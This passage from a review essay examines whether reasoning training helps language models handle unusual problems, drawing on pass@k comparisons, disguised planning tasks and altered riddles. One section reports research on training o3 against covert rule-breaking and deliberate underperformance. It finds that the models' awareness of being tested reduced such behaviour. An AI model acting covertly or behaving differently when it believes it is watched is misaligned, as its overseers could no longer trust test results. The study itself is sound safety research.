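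Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on these problems remained low after training, often 0%. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy cases where the old method still worked. On matrix-rank problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind but lowered it by 30 points on the unusual kind, where the untrained model had scored 70%. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a similar gap in programming tasks, with 60–70% success on unseen combinations of skills and almost no success on problems that needed a qualitatively new solution.

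Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, report a more encouraging result. They first trained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew its whole training history, and then rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to merge several replacements into one valid step and to carry out independent replacements together. It then solved problems that it had rarely solved before the reward training, even when given many more attempts. In a similar test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B applied its learned shortcuts to a type of problem that its training had never required. These procedures are new, but the models built them by compressing steps they already knew. The polynomial substitution doesn't come from compressing a search through fractions, so the two results are compatible.

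### Thinking over stored facts

A model can also face a new question about facts it already knows. For example, a model may be trained on the invented sentence "Tyler Oakridge was the first person to walk on Mars". It often fails when asked who first walked on Mars, although it answers easily if the sentence is in the prompt. In this reversal task, the model learns a fact with the name before the description, then must retrieve the name from the description.

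Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, asked whether thinking helps with such questions. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, already a reasoning model, on 7,140 documents about invented categories. Some questions required the model to connect two facts, like inferring that dogs are warm-blooded because dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. Others reversed a fact from the documents, and the model could also answer some of these by linking other facts.

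The team compared two remedies. One was data augmentation, which added facts that the documents implied so the model could learn the conclusions directly. The other trained the model to reason about what it had learned, first by imitating a few example chains of thought and then by reinforcement learning on 974 prompts. The augmented model also received reinforcement learning, but without a chain of thought, so rewards alone can't explain the difference between the two models.

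On the original dataset, thinking did much better than augmentation at linking facts, and on some questions it matched a model with all the documents in its prompt. The team had also taught the model a second set of 7,140 documents, with different invented names and some different kinds of property, but had used neither augmentation nor training to think on that set. On questions about these documents, augmentation gave no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, because it had supplied only particular conclusions from the first set. Thinking worked about as well as before, because the model had learned a way of recalling and connecting facts. But the second dataset had the same depth and branching as the first, so the test shows transfer to new facts within a familiar structure.

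Strict reversals, which offer no indirect route, were harder. Chaudhry and colleagues tested these with fictional celebrities. The model with ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question, while the thinking model sometimes succeeded. In one successful chain of thought, the model names one celebrity after another, recalls each description and compares it with the question. This replaces one backward retrieval with many forward ones, but it works only if the model comes up with the right name and recalls that celebrity's description correctly. The thinking model still scored well below what it could reach with the documents in its prompt.

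### Which changes deliberation survived

Deliberation worked best when models had to apply a practised procedure to new facts. It also worked on many longer problems, provided the chain of reasoning recorded the current state and the training covered a range of lengths. It failed almost completely in the letter models, which had seen only one length, and in the map models that only described their moves in words. Models could solve problems that needed a new combination of skills after they had practised combining other skills, but rarely after they had practised each skill alone.

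There is less evidence on wording and format. The letter models failed when the question contained stray symbols, but their training data had none, while a commercial model is trained on a lot of untidy text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests that a little variety in the training data may help a lot. In its controlled experiments, reasoning carried over to rare contexts if the initial training had included a small but sufficient number of examples of them.

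Deliberation mostly failed when the practised method stopped working and the model had to find an unrelated one. Most of these tests used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer and small sets of training problems, so they can't rule out that larger models with broader training would find such methods more often.

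## Comparing models before and after reasoning training

Researchers can study more broadly trained models by comparing one with published weights before and after reinforcement learning. They often know which problems the training used. These comparisons can show whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, and whether training on mathematics and code helps with other subjects.

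### Counting attempts with pass@k

A model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so it may fail a problem once and solve it on the next attempt. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then for one problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A benchmark score is the model's chance of solving each problem, averaged over all the problems. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem. After training, it solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest.

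| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 92% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer. But the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts, because the base model can occasionally solve problems that the trained model can't. If training had added new abilities without removing old ones, the trained model would stay ahead even with many attempts.

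*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the crossover in real models. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions given reasoning training, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was much the same for programming and image questions.

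The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. For two of those problems, Yue and colleagues calculated that the trained model's solutions were among the base model's more likely outputs. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly selects from methods the base model already has. Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model at every *k* they tested.

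### How much is guessing?

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of attempts is right. With a minimum of 10%, the base model in the example above scores zero and the trained model still scores 50%.

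In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead required both the answer and the chain of thought to be correct. They had another model judge the chains and checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

They also explain why rewarding only the answer can favour sound reasoning. Suppose a fifth of the model's chains of reasoning are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. Under the scoring formula used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a large group of responses, sound chains score about +1.46 on average and unsound ones about −0.36. Unsound chains that reach the right answer are still rewarded, but training favours sound chains overall. The argument holds only if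 the model already writes some sound chains, so it is compatible with the view that training selects existing methods.

Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a program has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests by luck. They also read the chains of thought for grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. These samples are small and the problems fairly easy, so guessing could still matter more on harder tests with numerical answers.

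### Longer training

Developers may stop training too soon. NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on varied tasks for many more steps than usual. It also periodically reset the reference copy of the model that limits how far the model can drift. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that ProRL reported lasting gains in what the model could solve on some difficult coding and out-of-distribution tasks, but plateaus on others.

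Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL's models question by question. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. They gave each model between about 1,000 and 16,000 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. These are the results for ProRL's second version:

| Solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
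| Only the model after ProRL | 9 | 39 |
| Only the model before ProRL | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

After reasoning training, the model solved 48 questions it had previously missed, but missed 175 it had previously solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because even two identical models would each miss a few questions that the other solved. But chance should produce roughly equal gains and losses, so it doesn't explain an imbalance this large.

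Still, ProRL often made the model much more reliable. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, where neighbouring points in a network must have different colours, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, though both the original and trained models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but at 1,024 attempts the original model led by 40% to 30%. The ProRL-trained model kept its lead on a few puzzle types at the largest number of attempts shown.

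ProRL started from a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so Wu and colleagues' comparison measures only what further reinforcement learning added, not the full difference between a reasoning model and a standard one.

### Learning a puzzle from zero

The clearest example of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, which introduced DELTA, a set of programming tasks. One family adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the factories, so no earlier model could have seen programs in it. In the main experiment, a factory had to accept only robots whose tape contained a given colour sequence.

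The 4-billion-parameter starting model solved none of 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed because it had no successes to reward. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched after about 100 steps to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for roughly 450 more steps, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

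It's hard to describe this as a small improvement in reliability, because the starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, which means its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 0.03%. The method didn't work on a harder Manufactoria family, where partial credit rose a little but the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. Training on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were similar enough. Puzzles about recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the main task, while equally difficult ones that treated colours as binary digits did not.

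The model also practised on 742 puzzles of the same kind as the test puzzles. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning with suitable feedback can teach a model to solve a new type of problem, but not that the trained model could solve an equally strange puzzle of a kind it hadn't practised.

### Why the studies disagree

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain how training can both add and remove solutions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, and pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. More practice on that problem can make success more reliable, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can also make the model's responses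 less varied and so remove rare solutions to other problems.

Their results fit this account. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model had solved. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This was possible because their method penalises wrong responses even when all eight are wrong.

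Chen and colleagues then built a training method that focuses on unsolved problems. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 changed by less than half a point, so the method mostly prevented losses.

The losses are mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail about 92% of the time. Training then seldom reinforces the right approach, and training on other problems can make the model even less likely to use it. Unusual problems may well be among those the base model rarely solves, although none of these studies selected problems for being unusual.

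*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can also produce new solutions by making familiar steps more reliable. For example, if a solution needs 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. No feasible number of samples would have revealed the ability before training, so the model would appear to have gained a new ability when measured by pass@k, even though every step was familiar. Whether that counts as new is partly a matter of definition, because a model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text and researchers have to choose how many attempts to allow before calling a problem unsolvable.

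The training method also matters. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. Their alternative raised it by 9.8 points over the original models. In each of three rounds, they measured which problems the model could solve, showed it a stronger model's reasoning on about 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Because the worked solutions came from a stronger model, this is partly distillation.

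Searching for information may give a model more room to improve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions that required searching a small collection of texts. Some test questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model couldn't and failed one that the base model could solve. That difference is small enough to be chance. On mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the trained model solved three problems that the base model couldn't and failed three that it could.

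*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports the more common result. With 64 attempts each, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, so the team canceled a longer training run. They had not tried ProRL's recipe. Overall, standard reinforcement learning seems to make models more reliable much more often than it expands the range of problems they can solve. That range expanded most clearly when training added help such as partial credit or a teacher's solutions.

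### From mathematics and code to other subjects

Soon after o1's release in 2024, AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin argued that its gains would mostly not extend beyond subjects with answers that a program can check. On this view, o1-style training needs an almost unlimited supply of practice problems that are easy to check, which exist for mathematics and programming but not for most writing. McLaughlin pointed to o1-preview's weak results in personal writing and on a test of emotional understanding.

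Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who led the Tulu 3 report, took the opposite view in early 2025 in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*. He argued that writing out steps suits how language models process information in any subject, and that training teaches them a general skill of spending more computation on harder problems. A language model could also judge answers where no exact check exists. He cited DeepSeek-R1's high rankings in creative writing and humour as evidence. But DeepSeek-R1 had other training besides reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and Lambert acknowledged that reasoning models were also benefiting from other improvements.

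OpenAI had human trainers compare anonymous responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. This shows that a large gain in mathematics can come without a similar gain in writing. But a preference for GPT-4o's prose doesn't show that thinking made o1-preview's prose worse, because the models differ in other ways and readers may care about style as well as reasoning.

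*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with the models they were trained from, to test whether gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects used for reinforcement learning and fell by 3.19 points in others. A few very large drops pulled the second average down, but accuracy outside the training subjects fell in 12 of the 18 models. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by about 11 points in mathematics and 6 in code, but their accuracy fell by 0.3 points on questions about law, finance, medicine and general facts.

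These 18 models differ in more than the subjects they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained each copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or other subjects. Training on mathematics helped with code but reduced accuracy on the knowledge questions. Oddly, training on the other subjects helped with mathematics but not with the knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code require similar reasoning, while legal and medical questions have less in common, even with each other. The model's lack of knowledge could also explain part of the result.

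Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter base model only on mathematics. They trained one to imitate a larger model's chains of thought, and the other through reinforcement learning with only the correct answers as a guide.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
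|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 28% | 50% | 54% |
| Graduate-level science | 43% | 56% | 58% |
| Programming | 30% | 22% | 41% |
| Planning | 11% | 69% | 65% |
| Medical questions | 38% | 35% | 40% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (average of four tests) | 46% | 21% | 53% |

Both methods improved performance in mathematics, but imitation damaged performance on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Huan and colleagues found that imitation also changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. The damage to other tasks is a serious drawback of distillation, despite its advantage in Yue and colleagues' tests.

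Some of the improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. A base model that has only learned to continue text often doesn't answer in the expected form, and any training on questions and answers can correct that. This may be why planning scores rose so sharply under both methods. Hu and colleagues avoided the problem in their 18-model comparison by excluding starting models that couldn't follow basic instructions. The difference in starting models could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Both found that reinforcement learning on mathematics can help with programming, and the gain on medical questions was also small in Huan and colleagues' results.

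### Safety rules as a test of transfer

Lambert's other main example was safety, where a model has to decide which requests to refuse. This is a useful test of transfer because the decision often depends on context, and no simple program can check it. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it said that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. It reported these results:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
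|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to ordinary harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Safe responses to difficult cases, including attempts to evade the rules | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| Safe responses to evasion attempts collected from people | 77% | 96% |
| Help with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 92.4% | 97.6% |

The last row matters because a model could do well on the others by refusing almost everything. But o1-preview also refused fewer of the harmless requests. The largest gains came on the difficult cases, as we would expect if OpenAI's claim about out-of-distribution robustness is right. However, OpenAI didn't say how those cases differed from the training examples. The two models also had different safety training, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from reasoning.

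OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method in more detail. The model first learns the text of the safety rules, then learns to identify the relevant ones and reason about them before answering. Another language model judges how well a response follows the rules, so the reward is less exact than a check on a mathematical answer. A model that learned only from examples of refusals might rely on particular words, while one that recalls the rule could apply it to a request phrased in a new way. OpenAI reported strong generalisation to out-of-distribution safety scenarios. These tests use rules the model has already learned, though possibly in new situations, so they are easier in one respect than a puzzle that introduces a new rule.

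In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried a harder version of the test. They used deliberative alignment to train o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations designed to differ greatly from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, which suggests that the training carried over to many new situations, though not all.

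However, the models' chains of thought often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, which became more common when the models were less aware. Part of the drop may therefore come from recognising tests, in which case o3 would act covertly more often in real use than the 0.4% measured in testing.

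## Familiar problems with altered wording or rules

Outside researchers can't inspect or retrain o1, but they can change the questions they give it. The answer to the well-known riddle "Which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of bricks?" is that they weigh the same. An altered version has two kilograms of feathers and one kilogram of bricks. The new question is no harder than the old one, but a model that relies on the memorised answer will get it wrong.

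Researchers test reasoning models and standard models on the original and altered versions of a problem and compare how much accuracy each kind loses. They also make milder changes that don't affect the answer, such as new names, irrelevant details or unfamiliar vocabulary. If deliberation helps with unusual problems, reasoning models should lose less accuracy.

### Common and rare versions of a task

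A language model first learns to predict ordinary text, so it may do better when the correct answer resembles that text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues had found this tendency in standard models, and in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) they looked for it in o1-preview.

In one task, o1-preview decoded messages written in a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Its accuracy was 92% when the decoded message was a highly probable piece of text and 47% when it was highly improbable. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, so a model that followed it reliably would have done equally well on both. o1-preview also did better on probable answers when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words or swapped articles with the words before them.

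McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Writing a chain of thought is still text prediction, so each step may favour likely words. And if o1 chooses among several chains, it may favour the one with the most plausible answer.

They also compared common and rare versions of five tasks, such as sorting a list in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, and forming an acronym from the first or second letter of each word. The earlier models did much worse on the rare versions, while o1-preview scored about the same on both.

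However, this could be a ceiling effect, where the test is too easy to reveal a difference. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, which left almost no room for a gap. McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*, so that a model has to compare later letters. On this version, o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. A gap also appeared between the common 13-place cipher and a rare 12-place one when the messages were less probable.

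The number of tokens in the chain of thought is another measure of difficulty, and it can vary even when accuracy is near 100%. OpenAI reports this number for o1, although the chain itself is hidden. o1-preview used far more tokens on the rare acronyms and the rare cipher than on the common ones, despite nearly identical accuracy. On the other three tasks, the counts hardly differed. The counts don't show what the extra tokens were for, but these results suggest that o1-preview reduced some of the accuracy gap between the common and rare versions by using more tokens on the rare ones.

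### Planning problems in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard planning test in which a hand moves one block at a time to build the required stacks. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, used it together with a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the words. Here is one problem in both versions:

| | Plain | Disguised |
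|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange. Red, orange and yellow are on the table. Red, blue and yellow have nothing on top, and the hand is empty. | *b* craves *c*. *a*, *c* and *d* have "planet". *a*, *b* and *d* have "province", and there is "harmony". |
| Goal | Orange is on blue. | *c* craves *b*. |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast *b* from *c* |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb *b* |
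| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack *c* |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome *c* from *b* |

The prompt gives all the rules in the new vocabulary. For instance, a model may "attack" an object only if the object has "province" and "planet" and there is "harmony". In plain terms, the hand can pick up a block only if the block has nothing on top and is on the table, and the hand is empty. o1-preview solved both versions of this problem, but it did much worse on disguised problems overall. These are the results for 600 problems with three to five blocks:

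| Version | Best standard model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Disguised with ordinary words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Disguised with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |

o1-preview was far ahead of the standard models on disguised problems, yet a system that worked only from the stated rules would have lost nothing. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in all three versions in about a tenth of a second each. The random-string prompts also used a different format, so the change of words may not explain the whole of that further drop.

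Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 a key that translated every term back into blocks and tables, it solved only 10% of the disguised problems, so recognising the puzzle would not have been enough for the standard models.

Valmeekam and colleagues then tried longer problems in plain language. o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. They also made 100 of the short problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, such as requiring *c* on *d* and *d* on *c*. o1-preview correctly called 27% of these impossible. It gave a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for 54%, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the rest.

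With random strings, it called 16% of the impossible problems impossible, but also 11.5% of the solvable ones. These rates are so close that an answer of "impossible" was only weak evidence that a problem couldn't be solved. Standard models had generally never given that answer.

More recent models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and disguises them with random strings.

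| Solver | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (standard model) | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Like o1-preview on rare acronyms, it seems to have made up for unfamiliarity by reasoning longer. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its reasoning training, although the two models differ in other ways.

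### Irrelevant details

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. This hardly affected the strongest models. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new ones, while o1-preview went from 96.0% to 92.7%. Some smaller models lost more, such as Gemma2-9b, which fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these drops as a sign of pattern matching, but acknowledge that the drops aren't statistically significant under a test their critics prefer.

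Their other test, which added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer, had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, since small kiwis still count, but o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. In another, o1-preview took 10% off a $291 shopping bill because the question mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before.

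| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27b | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

o1-preview lost 15 percentage points, about half as many as GPT-4o. But o1-mini, also a reasoning model, lost 28, nearly as many as GPT-4o's 32. Some of the added clauses are arguably unfair. One question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each, and a reader could reasonably think that the donation is supposed to matter.

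*QMFOL* (2026), a set of computer-generated logic problems, applies the same idea to newer models by adding up to 20 rules that aren't needed for the answer. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 68.1% with no extra rules to 54.7% with 20. At high reasoning effort, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.4%. Both results come from the same model, so differences in training data can't explain why the drop was smaller with reasoning on, though a ceiling effect could account for part of it. Extra rules in a formal logic problem may be easier to ignore than a misleading remark in a story.

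### Comparing the size of a drop

In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered 500 older AIME problems, the 30 from 2024 and a set of graduate-level science questions. For each problem, they had language models write a version with a new setting and the same answer. For example, a pair of equations about *x* and *y* became a question about the growth rates of two plants. They also made three versions with superficial changes, such as typing errors, a meaningless string of characters or the words "true is true" at the end.

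These are the results on the 500 older problems for two standard models and two reasoning models:

| Model | Original | Altered | Points lost | Share of score lost | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 19.7% | 8.1 | 29% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 74.2% | 65.9% | 8.3 | 11% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 42.9% | 9.9 | 19% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 82.8% | 9.2 | 10% | 115% |

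Huang and colleagues report the share of its score that each model lost, which makes the reasoning models look much more robust. In percentage points, all four models lost about the same. The proportional rise in errors gives the opposite ranking, because DeepSeek-R1 made few errors on the original problems and more than twice as many on the altered ones. A claim that one model is more robust is therefore safest when all three measures agree. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to problems, o1-preview did better than GPT-4o on all three.

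The scoring also exaggerates the drops. The score for an altered problem is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\min(A_1, A_2, A_3) + S\right)$$

Here *S* is 1 if the model solves the version with the new setting and 0 if it doesn't, and *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>3</sub> are defined the same way for the three damaged versions. The model gets credit for the damaged versions only if it solves all three. Suppose the alterations don't affect a model, and it has an independent 80% chance of solving each version of a problem. Its expected altered score is ½(0.8³ + 0.8), or about 66%, which looks like a drop of 14 points. In practice, a model's results on versions of the same problem are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller.

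On average, models lost 24.9% of their score on the older problems and 11.8% on those from 2024, a difference the scoring rule can't explain. Huang and colleagues attribute it to contamination, since models had more opportunity to train on the older exams. o1-preview also solved 74% of the older problems but 50% of the 2024 ones, although the typical human score was about the same on both. However, 30 problems are too few to conclude much about a single model. On the 2024 exam, o1-preview's drop amounted to half a problem, and o1-mini's score rose by one problem.

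### The "Alice in Wonderland" problem

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked this question with different small numbers, at least 30 times per version. The numbers don't affect the method, so accuracy should barely change.

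The best standard model, GPT-4o, was right 59% of the time on average, and most models were right less than 40% of the time. Accuracy also varied widely with the number of brothers and sisters. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Models did well when the question asked for the total number of girls, so they could add Alice to her sisters, but they often failed to do so when the question was about her brother.

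The team published the original problem in 2024, so newer models may have trained on it. To test reasoning models, they used three versions that the models were less likely to have seen. One replaces siblings with male and female friends, another asks about cousins, and the third involves two overlapping circles of colleagues. On average across the three, the largest standard models were right well under 20% of the time. Most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters were right between 30% and 60% of the time, and o1-preview and o3-mini were right more than 70% of the time.

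Still, the accuracy of most reasoning models continued to vary widely depending on the numbers in the problem. High exam scores also didn't reliably predict success on these problems. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 73% of the 2024 AIME but answered only 0.3% of the friends questions correctly. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison was o3-mini, from January 2025, so these figures don't describe current models. Nezhurina and colleagues also note that they used only a few kinds of problem.

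### When the famous answer is wrong

In the tests so far, a model that recognised the original problem could often still use the usual method. With altered riddles, recognising the original is a disadvantage, because the usual answer is now wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares real riddles, which need an inventive reading, with lookalikes that need only a literal one. All nine models did worse on the lookalikes, averaging 50.7% compared with 84.9% on the real riddles.

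Memory explains at least some of the success on the real riddles. When shown the first 40% of each riddle, some models could complete the rest almost word for word for up to 43% of the riddles. The models that recalled more riddles also answered more of them correctly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same weakness in tests on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

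Altered puzzles can be unfair if they look like misprints, or if the new version is harder for some other reason. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) addresses the second possibility. The researchers made famous puzzles trivial, then rewrote the trivial versions in a new setting so they no longer resembled the originals. On a subset of 64 problems, every model did better after the rewrite. The logic was the same, so the resemblance must have caused some of the errors. When the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were wrong, they usually gave the answer to the famous puzzle.

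This is the opposite of the Blocksworld result, where removing familiar wording made models perform worse. Familiar wording helps or hurts depending on whether it suggests the right method.

Deliberation can even lead a model back to the well-known answer. In a classic puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces another pair every month once it matures, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a version in which the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A standard model answered correctly. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial in its chain of thought, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the error happens.

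### Better generalisation or wider training data

Reasoning models' accuracy may drop less on altered problems because they are better at working from the question as written. Alternatively, their developers may have trained them on more kinds of problems, including altered versions of well-known ones, which would make the test less unusual for them than it looks.

Nezhurina and colleagues showed that training data alone can produce high scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a small standard model, almost never solved the original Alice problem. After they fine-tuned it on examples made from the same template, it was nearly always right on most sets of numbers and also did well when Bob replaced Alice. But it still did badly on a closely related problem that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the month after the Alice problem became public, showed the same pattern of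 successes and failures. The researchers suspect that Claude's training data included the problem, but they couldn't check.

The better evidence for generalisation comes from models whose extra training had little to do with the test. The 32-billion-parameter model s1.1 learned to reason by imitating only about 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, on problems unrelated to Alice. It answered 70% of the friends questions correctly, far more than much larger standard models. Its accuracy still varied a lot with the numbers in the question, so the training had made its reasoning on such questions more effective but not reliable.

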